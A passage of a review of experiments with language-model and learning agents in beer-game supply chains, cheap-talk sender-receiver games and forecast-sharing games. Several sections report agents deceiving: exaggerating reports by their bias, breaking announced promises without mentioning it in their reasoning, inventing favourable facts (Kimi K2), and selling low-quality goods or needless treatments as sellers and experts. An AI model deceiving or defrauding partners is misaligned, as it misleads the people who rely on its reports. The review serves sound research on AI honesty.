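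*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested eleven older models, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed the reduction in order swings that Croson and Donohue had found in people. But the test was strict, requiring a p-value (the chance of so large a difference if sharing had no effect) below 0.01. The original human result, at 0.028, would have failed, as would three of the four teams in the table on the same statistical test. Human replications are also mixed, with a significant effect at one of two universities. Sharing stock data probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than a count of two models out of eleven, or four out of four, makes it look.

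Firms may not want to share data with the whole supply chain. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing between only one pair of neighbours, such as the retailer and the wholesaler. It reports benefits comparable to those of full sharing but gives no figures for the difference. The study also replaced two agents in a chain of small Llama models with stronger models that shared data with each other, and orders became about as steady as in a chain made entirely of the stronger Qwen model.

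Adding one stronger model to a supply chain can raise the chain's total costs. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* placed a reasoning model upstream of the retailer in a chain of weaker models that shared no data. The reasoning model's own costs fell, but the chain's total rose. Using it as the retailer instead brought moderate gains, and when the models shared data, the reasoning model did no harm in any position. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a short version of the same work, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

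Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were self-interested, but their design made each player responsible for its own costs, so an agent that lowered them at the chain's expense was acting within its assigned role. The instruction in each round's prompt to "minimize the cost" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose cost. Repeating the experiment with an explicit instruction to minimise the chain's total cost would show whether the strong model was selfish or unable to see the effects of its orders.

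### Storms and fires

In November 2026, Joo and colleagues tested newer models that were clearly told to minimise the cost of the whole chain and knew the distribution of customer demand. An importer replaced the distributor, and its goods came through a port that a typhoon might close for three days. In normal weather, all four models kept the average bullwhip ratio below 1 at every company, so language models in a supply chain do not inevitably produce the bullwhip effect.

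Some runs then added a warning on day 11 of a 50% chance of closure, and an update on day 15 that raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. A three-day closure delays about 12 units, so the expected shortage under the first warning is 6 units. Joo and colleagues compared the models with an order-up-to chain in which only the importer adds stock, in an amount exactly equal to the expected shortage. The table gives the extra orders for the case where the update raised the risk.

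| Model | Cost above order-up-to chain, normal weather | Share of supply line counted | Extra orders (order-up-to chain = 1) | Added cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% | 0.9 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% | 1.8 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% | 3.3 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 27% at most | 2.4 | 169 |

On average, the warnings raised costs in every language-model chain. With just ten patterns of demand, only the increases for the two Claude models were statistically distinguishable from zero. An importer that stocked up by half the expected shortage saved about 8, so the warnings could reduce costs only a little but could raise them a lot.

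In three of the four chains, the retailer and the wholesaler also stocked up noticeably, although the port didn't supply them directly. Their extra orders drain the importer, the one company that needs the buffer. When Joo and colleagues had every company in the order-up-to chain stock up by the expected shortage before the port closed, the retailer's backlog fell but the importer's rose by more, and the chain's cost went up by 78. Sonnet's chain lost the most for a similar reason. Its wholesaler kept drawing on the importer's stock, and the importer ordered more while the port was shut, although nothing could arrive until it reopened.

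*MANGO Arena* (Amar, November 2026) adapts a different classroom game. Each of the four companies buys at one price, sells at a higher one and is scored on its own final cash and stock. In half the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. The agents can post public messages and may share orders, stocks and forecasts, but the rules ban side payments and any agreement that hurts customers.

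The four companies in the beer game could collude by agreeing on something that enriches all of them but harms the people who buy from them. In most games in this field, nobody outside the group is affected, so whatever helps the players as a group counts as cooperation.

None of the three small models that Amar tested proposed a side payment, and well over half of each model's messages shared ordinary business information. This is weak evidence of good conduct because Amar searched the messages by keyword and the agents knew that the facilitator recorded violations. The game also had no move for transferring money, so an agent could propose collusion but not carry it out.

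All three models amplified demand, largely by ordering nothing for a while and then ordering a large batch. A script that simply passed on each order also served every customer, and it did not amplify demand when there was no fire. The scoring may have encouraged large orders, because storing a unit cost only $1 per period, while a company that filled less than 90% of its orders faced disqualification.

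Amar also reran games with identical demand and settings. In one pair of runs with GPT-6 Luna, the factory's bullwhip ratio was 6.9 the first time and 113.4 the second. Three games per condition are too few to show how the fire changed any model's behaviour. Some calls to the models failed, and the program treated each failure as an order of zero, so a technical fault could look like an agent's decision.

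### Distrust or poor planning

An agent that orders too much may believe that demand has risen, may have overlooked goods already on order, or may doubt that its supplier will deliver. Telling every player the demand distribution largely removes the first explanation. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues went further, keeping customer demand constant and telling every player so. Players still amplified orders and gave too little weight to goods already on order. The researchers suggested that one cause was *coordination risk*, in which a player who can't be sure how the others will order may order extra as protection.

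Researchers can't distinguish a player's distrust of its supplier from poor planning by making demand known or by measuring Sterman's β alone. A low β looks like forgetfulness about goods on order, but a player who expects its supplier to run short has good reason to discount those goods. Jiang and colleagues called their agents short-sighted because the agents underweighted the supply line in every condition, but distrust of the supplier could have produced the same pattern.

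The factory's orders can partly separate distrust from poor planning, because the factory has no supplier to distrust. In the typhoon study, its capacity was unlimited and production always took three days. Yet the factories run by GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 counted only about half of what they had in production, a smaller share than the other companies run by the same models counted of their own supply lines. Sonnet's factory ordered slightly more when more was already on its way. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest poor planning, because distrust should make the factory count more of its supply line than the other companies do.

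Scripted partners allow a more direct test. Researchers can tell an agent that its partners follow a stated rule and that its supplier will always have enough stock. If the agent still orders too much, the cause is its planning. If it orders too much only when it doesn't know how its partners will behave, it is probably guarding against what they might do. Researchers could then make some of the scripted partners erratic to see whether the agent's caution matches the risk, as the deep Q-network's departures from the textbook policy apparently did.

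The test is harder to interpret when each player pays its own costs, because a supplier may then leave a customer short either by mistake or to save money. A customer will place the same large orders whether it doubts the supplier's goodwill or its competence. The experiments on sharing stock data don't show whether agents are honest either, because the program supplied the true figures and agents had no chance to lie.

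## Sender-receiver games

In a sender-receiver game, the *sender* observes a fact that the *receiver* needs, called the state, and chooses what message to send about it. The receiver sees only the message and takes an action that affects them both. A broker advising an investor is a sender, and so is a retailer who forecasts demand for a supplier that must pay for capacity. The message is cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, it binds no one, and the receiver can't check it.

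### Crawford and Sobel's game

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. The state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its action *a* to equal ω, while the sender wants it to equal ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's *bias*. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(*a* − ω)²  sender: −(*a* − ω − *b*)².

Suppose *b* is 0.1, meaning the sender wants the receiver to choose an action 0.1 above the number the sender saw. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0.4 would report 0.5. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then have a reason to report 0.6. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

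Vaguer messages can be. Suppose the sender says "low" when the state is below a cutoff *t* and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best response to each message is the average state behind it, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". At the cutoff the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal action has to lie halfway between them:

*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = 0.3.

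The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Neither a sender who sees 0.25 nor one who sees 0.35 gains by lying. The first wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". The second wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

In this example, no equilibrium has three messages, because each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, and three intervals that grow by 0.4 each time do not fit between 0 and 1. Even two messages require a bias below one quarter.

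There is also an equilibrium, called *babbling*, in which the sender's messages don't depend on the state, so the receiver ignores them and always chooses 0.5. Since no message changes that choice, the sender has no reason to say anything informative. Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero.

| With a bias of 0.1, the sender | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
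| reveals the exact state | 0 | 0.010 |
| sends two messages split at 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| babbles | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The sender's loss exceeds the receiver's by *b*², or 0.01, in every row, because a receiver who understands the messages makes errors that average out to zero. So the sender would also do best, on average, if it always revealed the state. But once it has seen the state, it gains by exaggerating, and the receiver knows this.

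A sender that could commit in advance to a reporting rule would avoid the problem. Commitment also makes the game easier to solve. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in games with finite lists of states and actions, a standard optimisation method quickly finds the best rule for a sender that can commit. Finding the sender's best equilibrium without commitment is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, though it is easy when the receiver has only two actions.

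### A learning sender and a receiver who keeps up

Theory leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that is a tabular Q-learner. The sender sees one of *K* evenly spaced states and sends one of *K* messages. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy, including how often it experiments, and always plays a best response.

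When the bias is zero, learning agents move away from babbling. Suppose every message is equally likely in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.9, the receiver's response to that message rises a little above 0.5. Sending that message now gives the sender a higher reward at 0.9 and a lower one at 0.1. The sender therefore learns to use it more often at 0.9 and to avoid it at 0.1, which makes the message more informative.

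Calvano and colleagues prove that any language the sender settles on must meet three conditions: states that share a message are consecutive, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, these conditions guarantee at least 98% of the payoff gain that full honesty would bring over babbling. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the sender's final language yielded between 98.0% and 99.5% of that gain.

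The 98% figure overstates the language's precision. In the worst case, the ten states on each side of the middle fall into groups of one, two, three and four, which leaves nine distinguishable meanings for 21 states. Squared losses penalise confusion between neighbouring states only lightly. The same language scores only about 68% on *mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes.

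Exploration prevented full honesty in all the simulations, even those in which the sender started out fully honest. Suppose an otherwise honest sender picks a random message 10% of the time. After the message for 0.2, the receiver's best action is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.23. After the message for 0.15, it is 0.185, which is closer to 0.2. The sender therefore learns to send the message for 0.15 when the state is 0.2. This exaggeration spreads until states near each end of the range share messages.

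By the end of the simulations, the sender chose messages at random only 0.1% of the time, so the randomness that kept it from becoming fully honest must have come earlier, when it was still choosing almost at random. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the randomness very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

### Why a biased sender never settles

With a bias of more than half the gap between neighbouring states, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning. The sender's language keeps changing forever. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it usually followed a cycle that Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator":

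1. The highest states share one or a few messages, and this part of the language stays fixed.
2. Each lower state has nearly its own message. Because the sender wants a higher action, it learns to use the message that belongs to a state further up.
3. The message that once meant the lowest state falls out of use, apart from random exploration. The receiver treats it as no news and chooses about 0.5.
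4. That action suits the sender when the state is near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the rotation continues.

On average, both players earned more during these cycles than in the best equilibrium. The sender's exaggeration never misleads the receiver, who always knows what each message currently means. The sender also benefits from being understood, because its average loss is the receiver's loss plus *b*².

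This result depends heavily on the receiver. It still holds if the receiver has to learn but learns faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would get less information and that the cycles might then collapse into babbling. Reducing the randomness of exploration more slowly eventually left the biased sender worse off, which is the opposite of its effect in the case without bias.

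### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had both players learn from their own payoffs. The game had six states from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. Every simulation converged, and most ended in or very near an equilibrium.

The messages became less informative as the bias rose. In this version, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was almost zero. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended in the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium, they babbled. More exploration during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

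Condorelli and Furlan's learners settled, whereas the biased sender of Calvano and colleagues cycled. The most likely explanation is that the receiver responds differently to unused messages in the two studies. Condorelli and Furlan let exploration fade to zero, so the receiver keeps the last response it learned for a message that falls out of use. If exploration never stops completely and the receiver always best-responds, it comes to treat an unused message as a sign that the state is average, which gives the sender a reason to use that message again. Neither result holds generally for learning with a biased sender.

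In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. This can't happen in equilibrium, and Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation.

### Language models as senders

Language models start with a language, so researchers can compare a message's literal meaning with the state. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from each message after learning how the model's messages related to the state. The table gives informativeness as mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

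| Bias | Messages in the best equilibrium | Informativeness of that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one per state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' reports revealed far more about the state than any equilibrium allows, but they weren't literally true, because they typically gave the state plus the model's bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Stressing honesty instead of payoffs in the prompt made almost no difference.

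A sender does best by reporting ω + *b* to a receiver who takes numbers at face value, but gains nothing from doing so once the receiver has learned to subtract the bias. The high informativeness is therefore better evidence that the models exaggerated predictably than that they were honest.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models could have calculated the intervals or recalled them, since the formula is standard. In a further test, the prompt gave a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored this number and stated the true intervals, in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 followed the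 false number, so it may have relied on recall in the earlier test.

Vagueness generally did not help the sender in this experiment. With a bias of 0.12, the sender loses about 0.050 on average in the two-message equilibrium, but only 0.014 with a fully revealing code that the receiver has learned to read. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can strategise but lack the propensity to do so. The results support the first claim well for some of the models, but testing the second requires a game in which vagueness lowers the sender's loss.

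People also tend to reveal more than theory predicts, according to experiments reviewed in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026). Human receivers often trust biased messages too much, although some studies find them too cautious.

### Language models as receivers

*Verification Required* (2026) reports a tournament in which language models played both roles and the receiver could verify some claims. Models that did well as senders tended to do badly as receivers. In a small version of the game, Kimi K2 did well by inventing and exaggerating favourable facts, but receivers caught it more often in a larger version. A Gemini model that mostly left information out made receivers suspicious and persuaded them less.

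The study then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver could verify every claim, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts and instead revealed only the true ones that were favourable. As messages became less credible, the receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic. A sensible receiver should respond this way, but a single pair of models can't show how common this response is.

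### Messages before other games

In some experiments, players send messages about what they will do rather than about a hidden fact. In theory, such a promise should have no effect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games, including a public goods game. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In the two-action games, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where they could gain from it. When they broke a promise, most of the models usually did not mention it in their reasoning.

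The headline rate sounds worse than it is, because the researchers assigned the announcements, covering every possible combination, and the models never chose to make the promises they broke. A model that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in a game with two actions and five times out of six in a game with six. There were three games of each type, so if all six count equally, ignoring the announcements would give a rate of about 67%. Some departures also helped everyone, as when a player volunteers for a necessary task after nobody has announced that they will do it.

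Lore and Heydari let small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write a one-sentence message before each round of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round deviated from a smooth trend. Messages reduced this deviation in most combinations of model and setting. For Qwen 2.5 7B in a business setting, the typical deviation fell from 0.41 to 0.005. A smaller deviation doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, since two players who defect in every round also play steadily.

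### Markets with hidden quality

A seller who knows a product's quality is a strongly biased sender, because the seller wants buyers to think the quality is high even when it is low. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with fixed prices in which GPT-4o agents played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4.

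When only ratings restrained sellers, an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13%, were fraudulent. Sellers were then allowed to back a claim of high quality with a *warrant*, an $8 deposit that went to the buyer if a challenge proved the claim false. A caught seller lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims backed by warrants, sellers earn less from fraud than from honestly selling high-quality goods. With warrants available, fraudulent sales fell to 14.0 per run, or about 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. However, each condition had only five runs, and warrants barely reduced fraud in another test where sellers received messages about a price war.

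With some services, customers can't tell even afterwards what they needed. A driver whose car now works doesn't know whether it required the expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability. The big treatment cost the expert 6 and fixed either problem, while the small treatment cost 2 and fixed only the small one. Experts posted a price for each treatment.

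If consumers can verify which treatment they receive, they can infer the expert's incentives from its prices. At prices of 7 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. At 8 and 3, it earns 2 on the big treatment and 1 on the small one, so it gains by recommending the big treatment to everyone. Competition among self-interested experts should therefore lead to equal margins and honest advice.

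The models' one-shot markets mostly broke down, with consumers staying out, unless experts were liable for fixing the problem or were instructed to value total welfare. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most consumers in, but fraud persisted unless experts were instructed to care about others' payoffs. Letting consumers recognise experts from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Consumers looked at price levels and ignored margins, so they failed to work out when an expert had a reason to lie, and markets with verification did no better than unregulated ones.

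### Separating honesty from credulity

Sender-receiver games let researchers measure the sender's honesty and the receiver's credulity separately, which helps because either agent could have caused a poor result for the pair. Comparing the message with the true state shows how far the sender distorts the facts. Comparing the receiver's action with the best action, given how that sender's messages relate to the state, shows whether the receiver trusts too much or too little.

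Honesty and informativeness also need separate measures. A sender who always reports the true state ω and one who always reports ω + 0.1 are equally informative to a receiver who knows their habits, but a receiver who takes reports literally can rely only on the first. The Q-learners convey a lot of information without any disposition to be honest, because they just repeat messages that have earned high rewards.

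A scripted receiver would give a better test of honesty. Researchers could tell the sender that the receiver will act on the exact number it hears. With a bias of 0.1, a sender could then get its ideal action by exaggerating, while an honest sender would lose 0.01 per round. A larger bias would increase that loss, and a sender that still reported the true state would give evidence of honesty that informative messages alone can't. To measure credulity, researchers could instead script the sender, vary how much it exaggerates, and check whether the receiver adjusts its corrections to match.

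## Forecast-sharing games

In a forecast-sharing game, a buyer who knows more about future demand sends a report to a supplier, who must pay for production capacity in advance. The report is cheap talk, so the buyer is free to exaggerate. The supplier therefore has to judge whether to believe it, unlike in beer game experiments where a program shared the true stock figures.

The standard version comes from *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011), which reports a laboratory experiment with people. The buyer in this version is a manufacturer.

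### The rules

Each round has four steps:

1. The manufacturer sees a private forecast *f*, which is equally likely to be any number from −150 to 150.
2. It sends the supplier a report of *f*, true or false.
3. The supplier chooses a capacity *K* and pays for it.
4. Customers demand *D* = 250 + *f* + *e* units, where *e* is a random shock that neither player could foresee. The manufacturer buys as many of these units as the supplier can make.

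In the hardest version, a unit of capacity costs 60 and *e* ranges evenly from −75 to 75. The manufacturer pays the supplier 75 for each unit and resells it for 100. The payoffs are

supplier: 75 × min(*D*, *K*) − 60*K*  manufacturer: 25 × min(*D*, *K*).

Because the supplier bears the whole cost of unused capacity, it should add capacity only while the chance of selling the next unit is at least 60/75, or 80%. If it knows *f*, demand will lie between 175 + *f* and 325 + *f* and the supplier should build 205 + *f*, the capacity at which the chance of selling the last unit is 80%. A supplier that fully believes a report of +100 therefore builds 305.

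A supplier who ignores the report is uncertain about both *f* and *e*. For a capacity *K* between 25 and 175, the chance that demand is below *K* is (*K* − 25)²/90,000. Setting this equal to 20% gives a capacity of about 159.

### Why reports carry no information in theory

Suppose the forecast is 0 and the supplier believes whatever the manufacturer reports. If the manufacturer reports 0, the supplier builds 205 units and sells 202 on average, which earns the manufacturer 5,050 and the supplier 2,850. If the manufacturer reports +100, the supplier builds 305 and sells about 249. The manufacturer's profit rises to about 6,217 and the supplier's falls to 350.

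In Crawford and Sobel's game, the receiver can believe a vague report from a sender with a small bias, because the sender doesn't want the receiver to go too far. This manufacturer never wants less capacity, because extra capacity costs it nothing. If two reports led to different capacities, it would send the one that led to more, unless the lower capacity already covered every possible level of demand, and a supplier would never build that much at these prices. The only equilibrium is therefore babbling, in which the supplier ignores the report.

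Both players lose from this. The table gives average profits per round.

| | Manufacturer | Supplier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier ignores reports | 3,755 | 1,717 | 5,472 |
| Honest reports, fully believed | 5,050 | 2,850 | 7,900 |

The pair's highest possible total is 8,200, which they reach if the supplier builds 235 + *f*. Theory therefore predicts an efficiency of 67%, compared with 96% when reports are honest and the supplier believes them. As in the trust game, only one player is tempted to take advantage of the other, because a supplier who believes an honest report maximises its own profit by acting on it.

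Özer and colleagues ran four treatments, combining a high or low capacity cost (60 or 15) with high or low uncertainty (a shock range of ±75 or ±25). To show why these settings matter, the last column gives the most that a manufacturer with an average forecast could gain by lying to a supplier who believes everything.

| Capacity cost | Shock | Capacity if the supplier ignores reports | Capacity if it believes +100 | Largest gain from lying |
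|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±75 | 159 | 305 | 1,200 |
| 60 | ±25 | 160 | 335 | 400 |
| 15 | ±75 | 341 | 395 | 75 |
| 15 | ±25 | 340 | 365 | 25 |

When capacity is cheap, the supplier already builds nearly all the manufacturer could want, so the manufacturer gains little by lying about its forecast. In theory, its reports should be uninformative in every row, however small the gain from lying.

### What people did

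People's reports were informative in all four treatments. Manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more capacity. The effect was weakest with high cost and high uncertainty, where lying is most profitable. There, a forecast 10 units higher went with a report 6.5 units higher, and a report 10 units higher went with 6.3 more units of capacity. Theory predicts that both increases would be zero, while honest reports and full belief would make both 10 units.

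Only eight people took part in that treatment, though each played 100 rounds. Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated it at two universities, with 30 rounds and a random anonymous partner in each round (*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*). The table compares their results with the first 30 rounds of the original. The last two rows are calculated from the fitted lines.

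| | Original | Cornell | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 46 | 44 |
| Slope of report on forecast | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Slope of capacity on report | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Exaggeration when the forecast is average | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Capacity after that report | 204 | 222 | 212 |

The result replicated clearly at both sites. People lied, but less than they could have. In the line fitted to the original data, manufacturers exaggerated by about 116 units at the lowest possible forecast and by about 9 at the highest.

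A pair that followed the original lines exactly would earn about 88% of the best possible total, above the 67% that theory predicts. Real pairs would earn somewhat less because their choices scattered around the lines.

It is less clear whether the suppliers trusted too much. A slope below 1 suggests caution, and some caution is right when reports are inflated and erratic. The regression results imply that a report 10 units higher went with a true forecast about 8.6 units higher in the original, 7.6 at Cornell and 6.7 at Michigan. Suppliers raised capacity by 6.6, 6.1 and 5.9 units for the same increase, somewhat less than the reports warranted, especially in the original.

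They also built too much overall. Given how noisy the reports were, the best capacity after an average report was roughly 190. Overbuilding could be a sign of trust or an ordinary inventory mistake. Zhang and colleagues' study of how well language models reproduce such experiments describes an older one in which people chose how much of a product to stock without receiving any report, and ordered too much when the product had a low profit margin. A supplier with costly capacity is in the same position, so the slope is better evidence of trust than the amount built.

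### Trust and the dislike of deceiving

Özer and colleagues argue that trust is a matter of degree, whereas earlier research on forecast sharing assumed that firms trust each other completely or not at all. Their model adds two parameters to the game, one for each role.

The supplier's parameter α is the weight it gives to the report. In outline, a supplier who hears a report *m* acts as if the forecast were

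α*m* + (1 − α)*f′*,

where *f′* is a random draw from the forecasts it thinks possible. At α = 0 it ignores the report, and at α = 1 it believes it fully.

The manufacturer's parameter β measures how strongly it dislikes deceiving the supplier. It maximises its profit minus β|*m* − *f*|, where *m* is its report and *f* is its forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0 and the supplier believes every report. If the manufacturer reports honestly, it would sell an extra unit of capacity 80% of the time. It earns 25 per unit sold, so the extra unit is worth 25 × 0.8 = 20 to it. A manufacturer with β of 20 or more therefore tells the truth. With β = 10, it exaggerates until an extra unit is worth only 10, which happens when it reports +60 and the supplier builds 265 units.

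That manufacturer would add 60 units to any forecast of up to 90, so its reports would have a slope of 1 over that range even though none of them were true.

The two parameters also interact. If the supplier gives the report only half weight, each unit of exaggeration raises capacity by half a unit, so the manufacturer has less to gain by lying. A manufacturer may look honest because it dislikes deceiving or because it doesn't expect the supplier to believe it.

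### Repeated play and the risk of being caught

The original main treatment gave people new partners in every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Even so, neither reports nor capacities showed a significant trend over 100 rounds. Trust among these players did not fade the way contributions to public goods usually do.

Özer and colleagues also studied repeated dealings between the same partners and the effect of feedback. A calculation in the style of grim trigger suggests why both should matter. If the supplier believes every report until it catches a lie and then ignores reports forever, a manufacturer caught lying loses about 1,295 per round on average from then on.

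If the supplier learned the true forecast after each round, it would catch every lie. A manufacturer can gain at most 1,200 from a lie, so it does best by being honest if the continuation probability is at least 1,200/(1,200 + 1,295), or about 0.48.

If the supplier sees only the order, the manufacturer can blame the market for weak sales. The supplier can be certain of a lie only when demand falls more than 75 below the level the report implied. An exaggeration of *x* units, up to 150, causes such a shortfall with probability *x*/150. Each exaggerated unit earns the manufacturer about 20 now and risks 1,295/150, or about 8.6, in each later round. Honesty in this case requires a continuation probability of at least 20/(20 + 8.6), or about 0.70. Small exaggerations set this limit because they earn the most profit per unit of risk.

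Real people may respond less to the risk of detection than this suggests. *Information Reliability in Supply Chains* describes an experiment in which several regional managers reported forecasts to a central planner. Giving the managers identical information about local demand made untrustworthy reports detectable but did not deter misreporting. Sharing information still improved profit significantly in every treatment.

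### Language models in the same game

Zhang and colleagues repeated the high-cost, high-uncertainty treatment with eleven language models. For each model, 40 simulated manufacturers and 40 simulated suppliers played 30 rounds, saw the history of earlier rounds and had instructions to maximise profit. All eleven models sent informative reports when playing manufacturers, and all except the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, used the reports when playing suppliers. The table shows the slopes for seven of the models.

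| | Slope of report on forecast | Slope of capacity on report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| *People, two replications* | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

The supplier slopes are uncertain. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Zhang and colleagues give 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

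The test that ten of the eleven models passed was also easy to pass. It required only a positive, statistically significant slope, and with 1,200 decisions per role, even a weak response is significant. GPT-3.5 passed although its supplier raised capacity by only 2 units for every 10-unit increase in the reported forecast.

The pass mark rewards behaviour that is a mistake in theory, since both slopes are zero in equilibrium. Llama 3.2 3B's supplier came closest to this prediction, but it seems to have done so by playing badly rather than by working out that it shouldn't trust the manufacturer. It often built less than 159, which is too little even for a supplier that ignores every report, and its own manufacturers' reports contained some information that it could have profited from using.

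When Qwen 2.5 72B played the manufacturer, it mostly reported its true forecasts. As the supplier, it responded strongly to reports but often built more capacity than would have been most profitable even if every report were true, so trust alone can't explain the excess. It may have built enough to meet expected demand without accounting for the cost of unused capacity. After an honest report of +100, for example, expected demand is 350, but the most profitable capacity is 305. In the inventory experiment, which had no reports, six of the models also ordered too much of a low-margin product, averaging between 110 and 171 units when the best order was 75.

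Qwen 2.5 32B's suppliers made the opposite mistake. The manufacturers' reports rose almost one for one with the truth, but the suppliers adjusted capacity by about a third as much. This may reflect distrust of an honest partner, but suppliers that kept building the same amount would also respond weakly to the reports, even if they trusted them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar habit in the written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to respond to uncertainty by settling on one quantity and repeating it, especially in capacity decisions like these.

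The same habit helps explain why the models' responses differed from people's even when the average effect matched. The models' choices clustered too closely compared with people's, which vary a good deal from round to round. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason before deciding brought its choices in this game closer to people's overall, but made the match worse in several other experiments. Reproducing the human effect therefore does not by itself make these models good substitutes for human suppliers.

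### Newer models in related games

The eleven models are old, and Zhang and colleagues left out dedicated reasoning models. This omission may matter, because the non-reasoning model that *Verification Required* singles out did extremely poorly in that paper's persuasion game. Researchers have tested newer models on tasks involving private information about demand, but apparently not in the forecast-sharing game. In September 2026, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* still called it an open question whether language models misjudge biased messages in the same ways people do.

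The closest test is a bargaining game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the state of demand. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest in none. If this carries over to forecast sharing, poor arithmetic is less likely to explain a strong model's errors than it was to explain those of the older models.

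Liang and Xu also found that allowing only numerical offers, with no words, raised GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3%. However, a forecast doesn't commit the manufacturer to anything, while an offer in Liang and Xu's game becomes binding if the other side accepts it, so the buyer reveals information through the terms it is willing to agree to.

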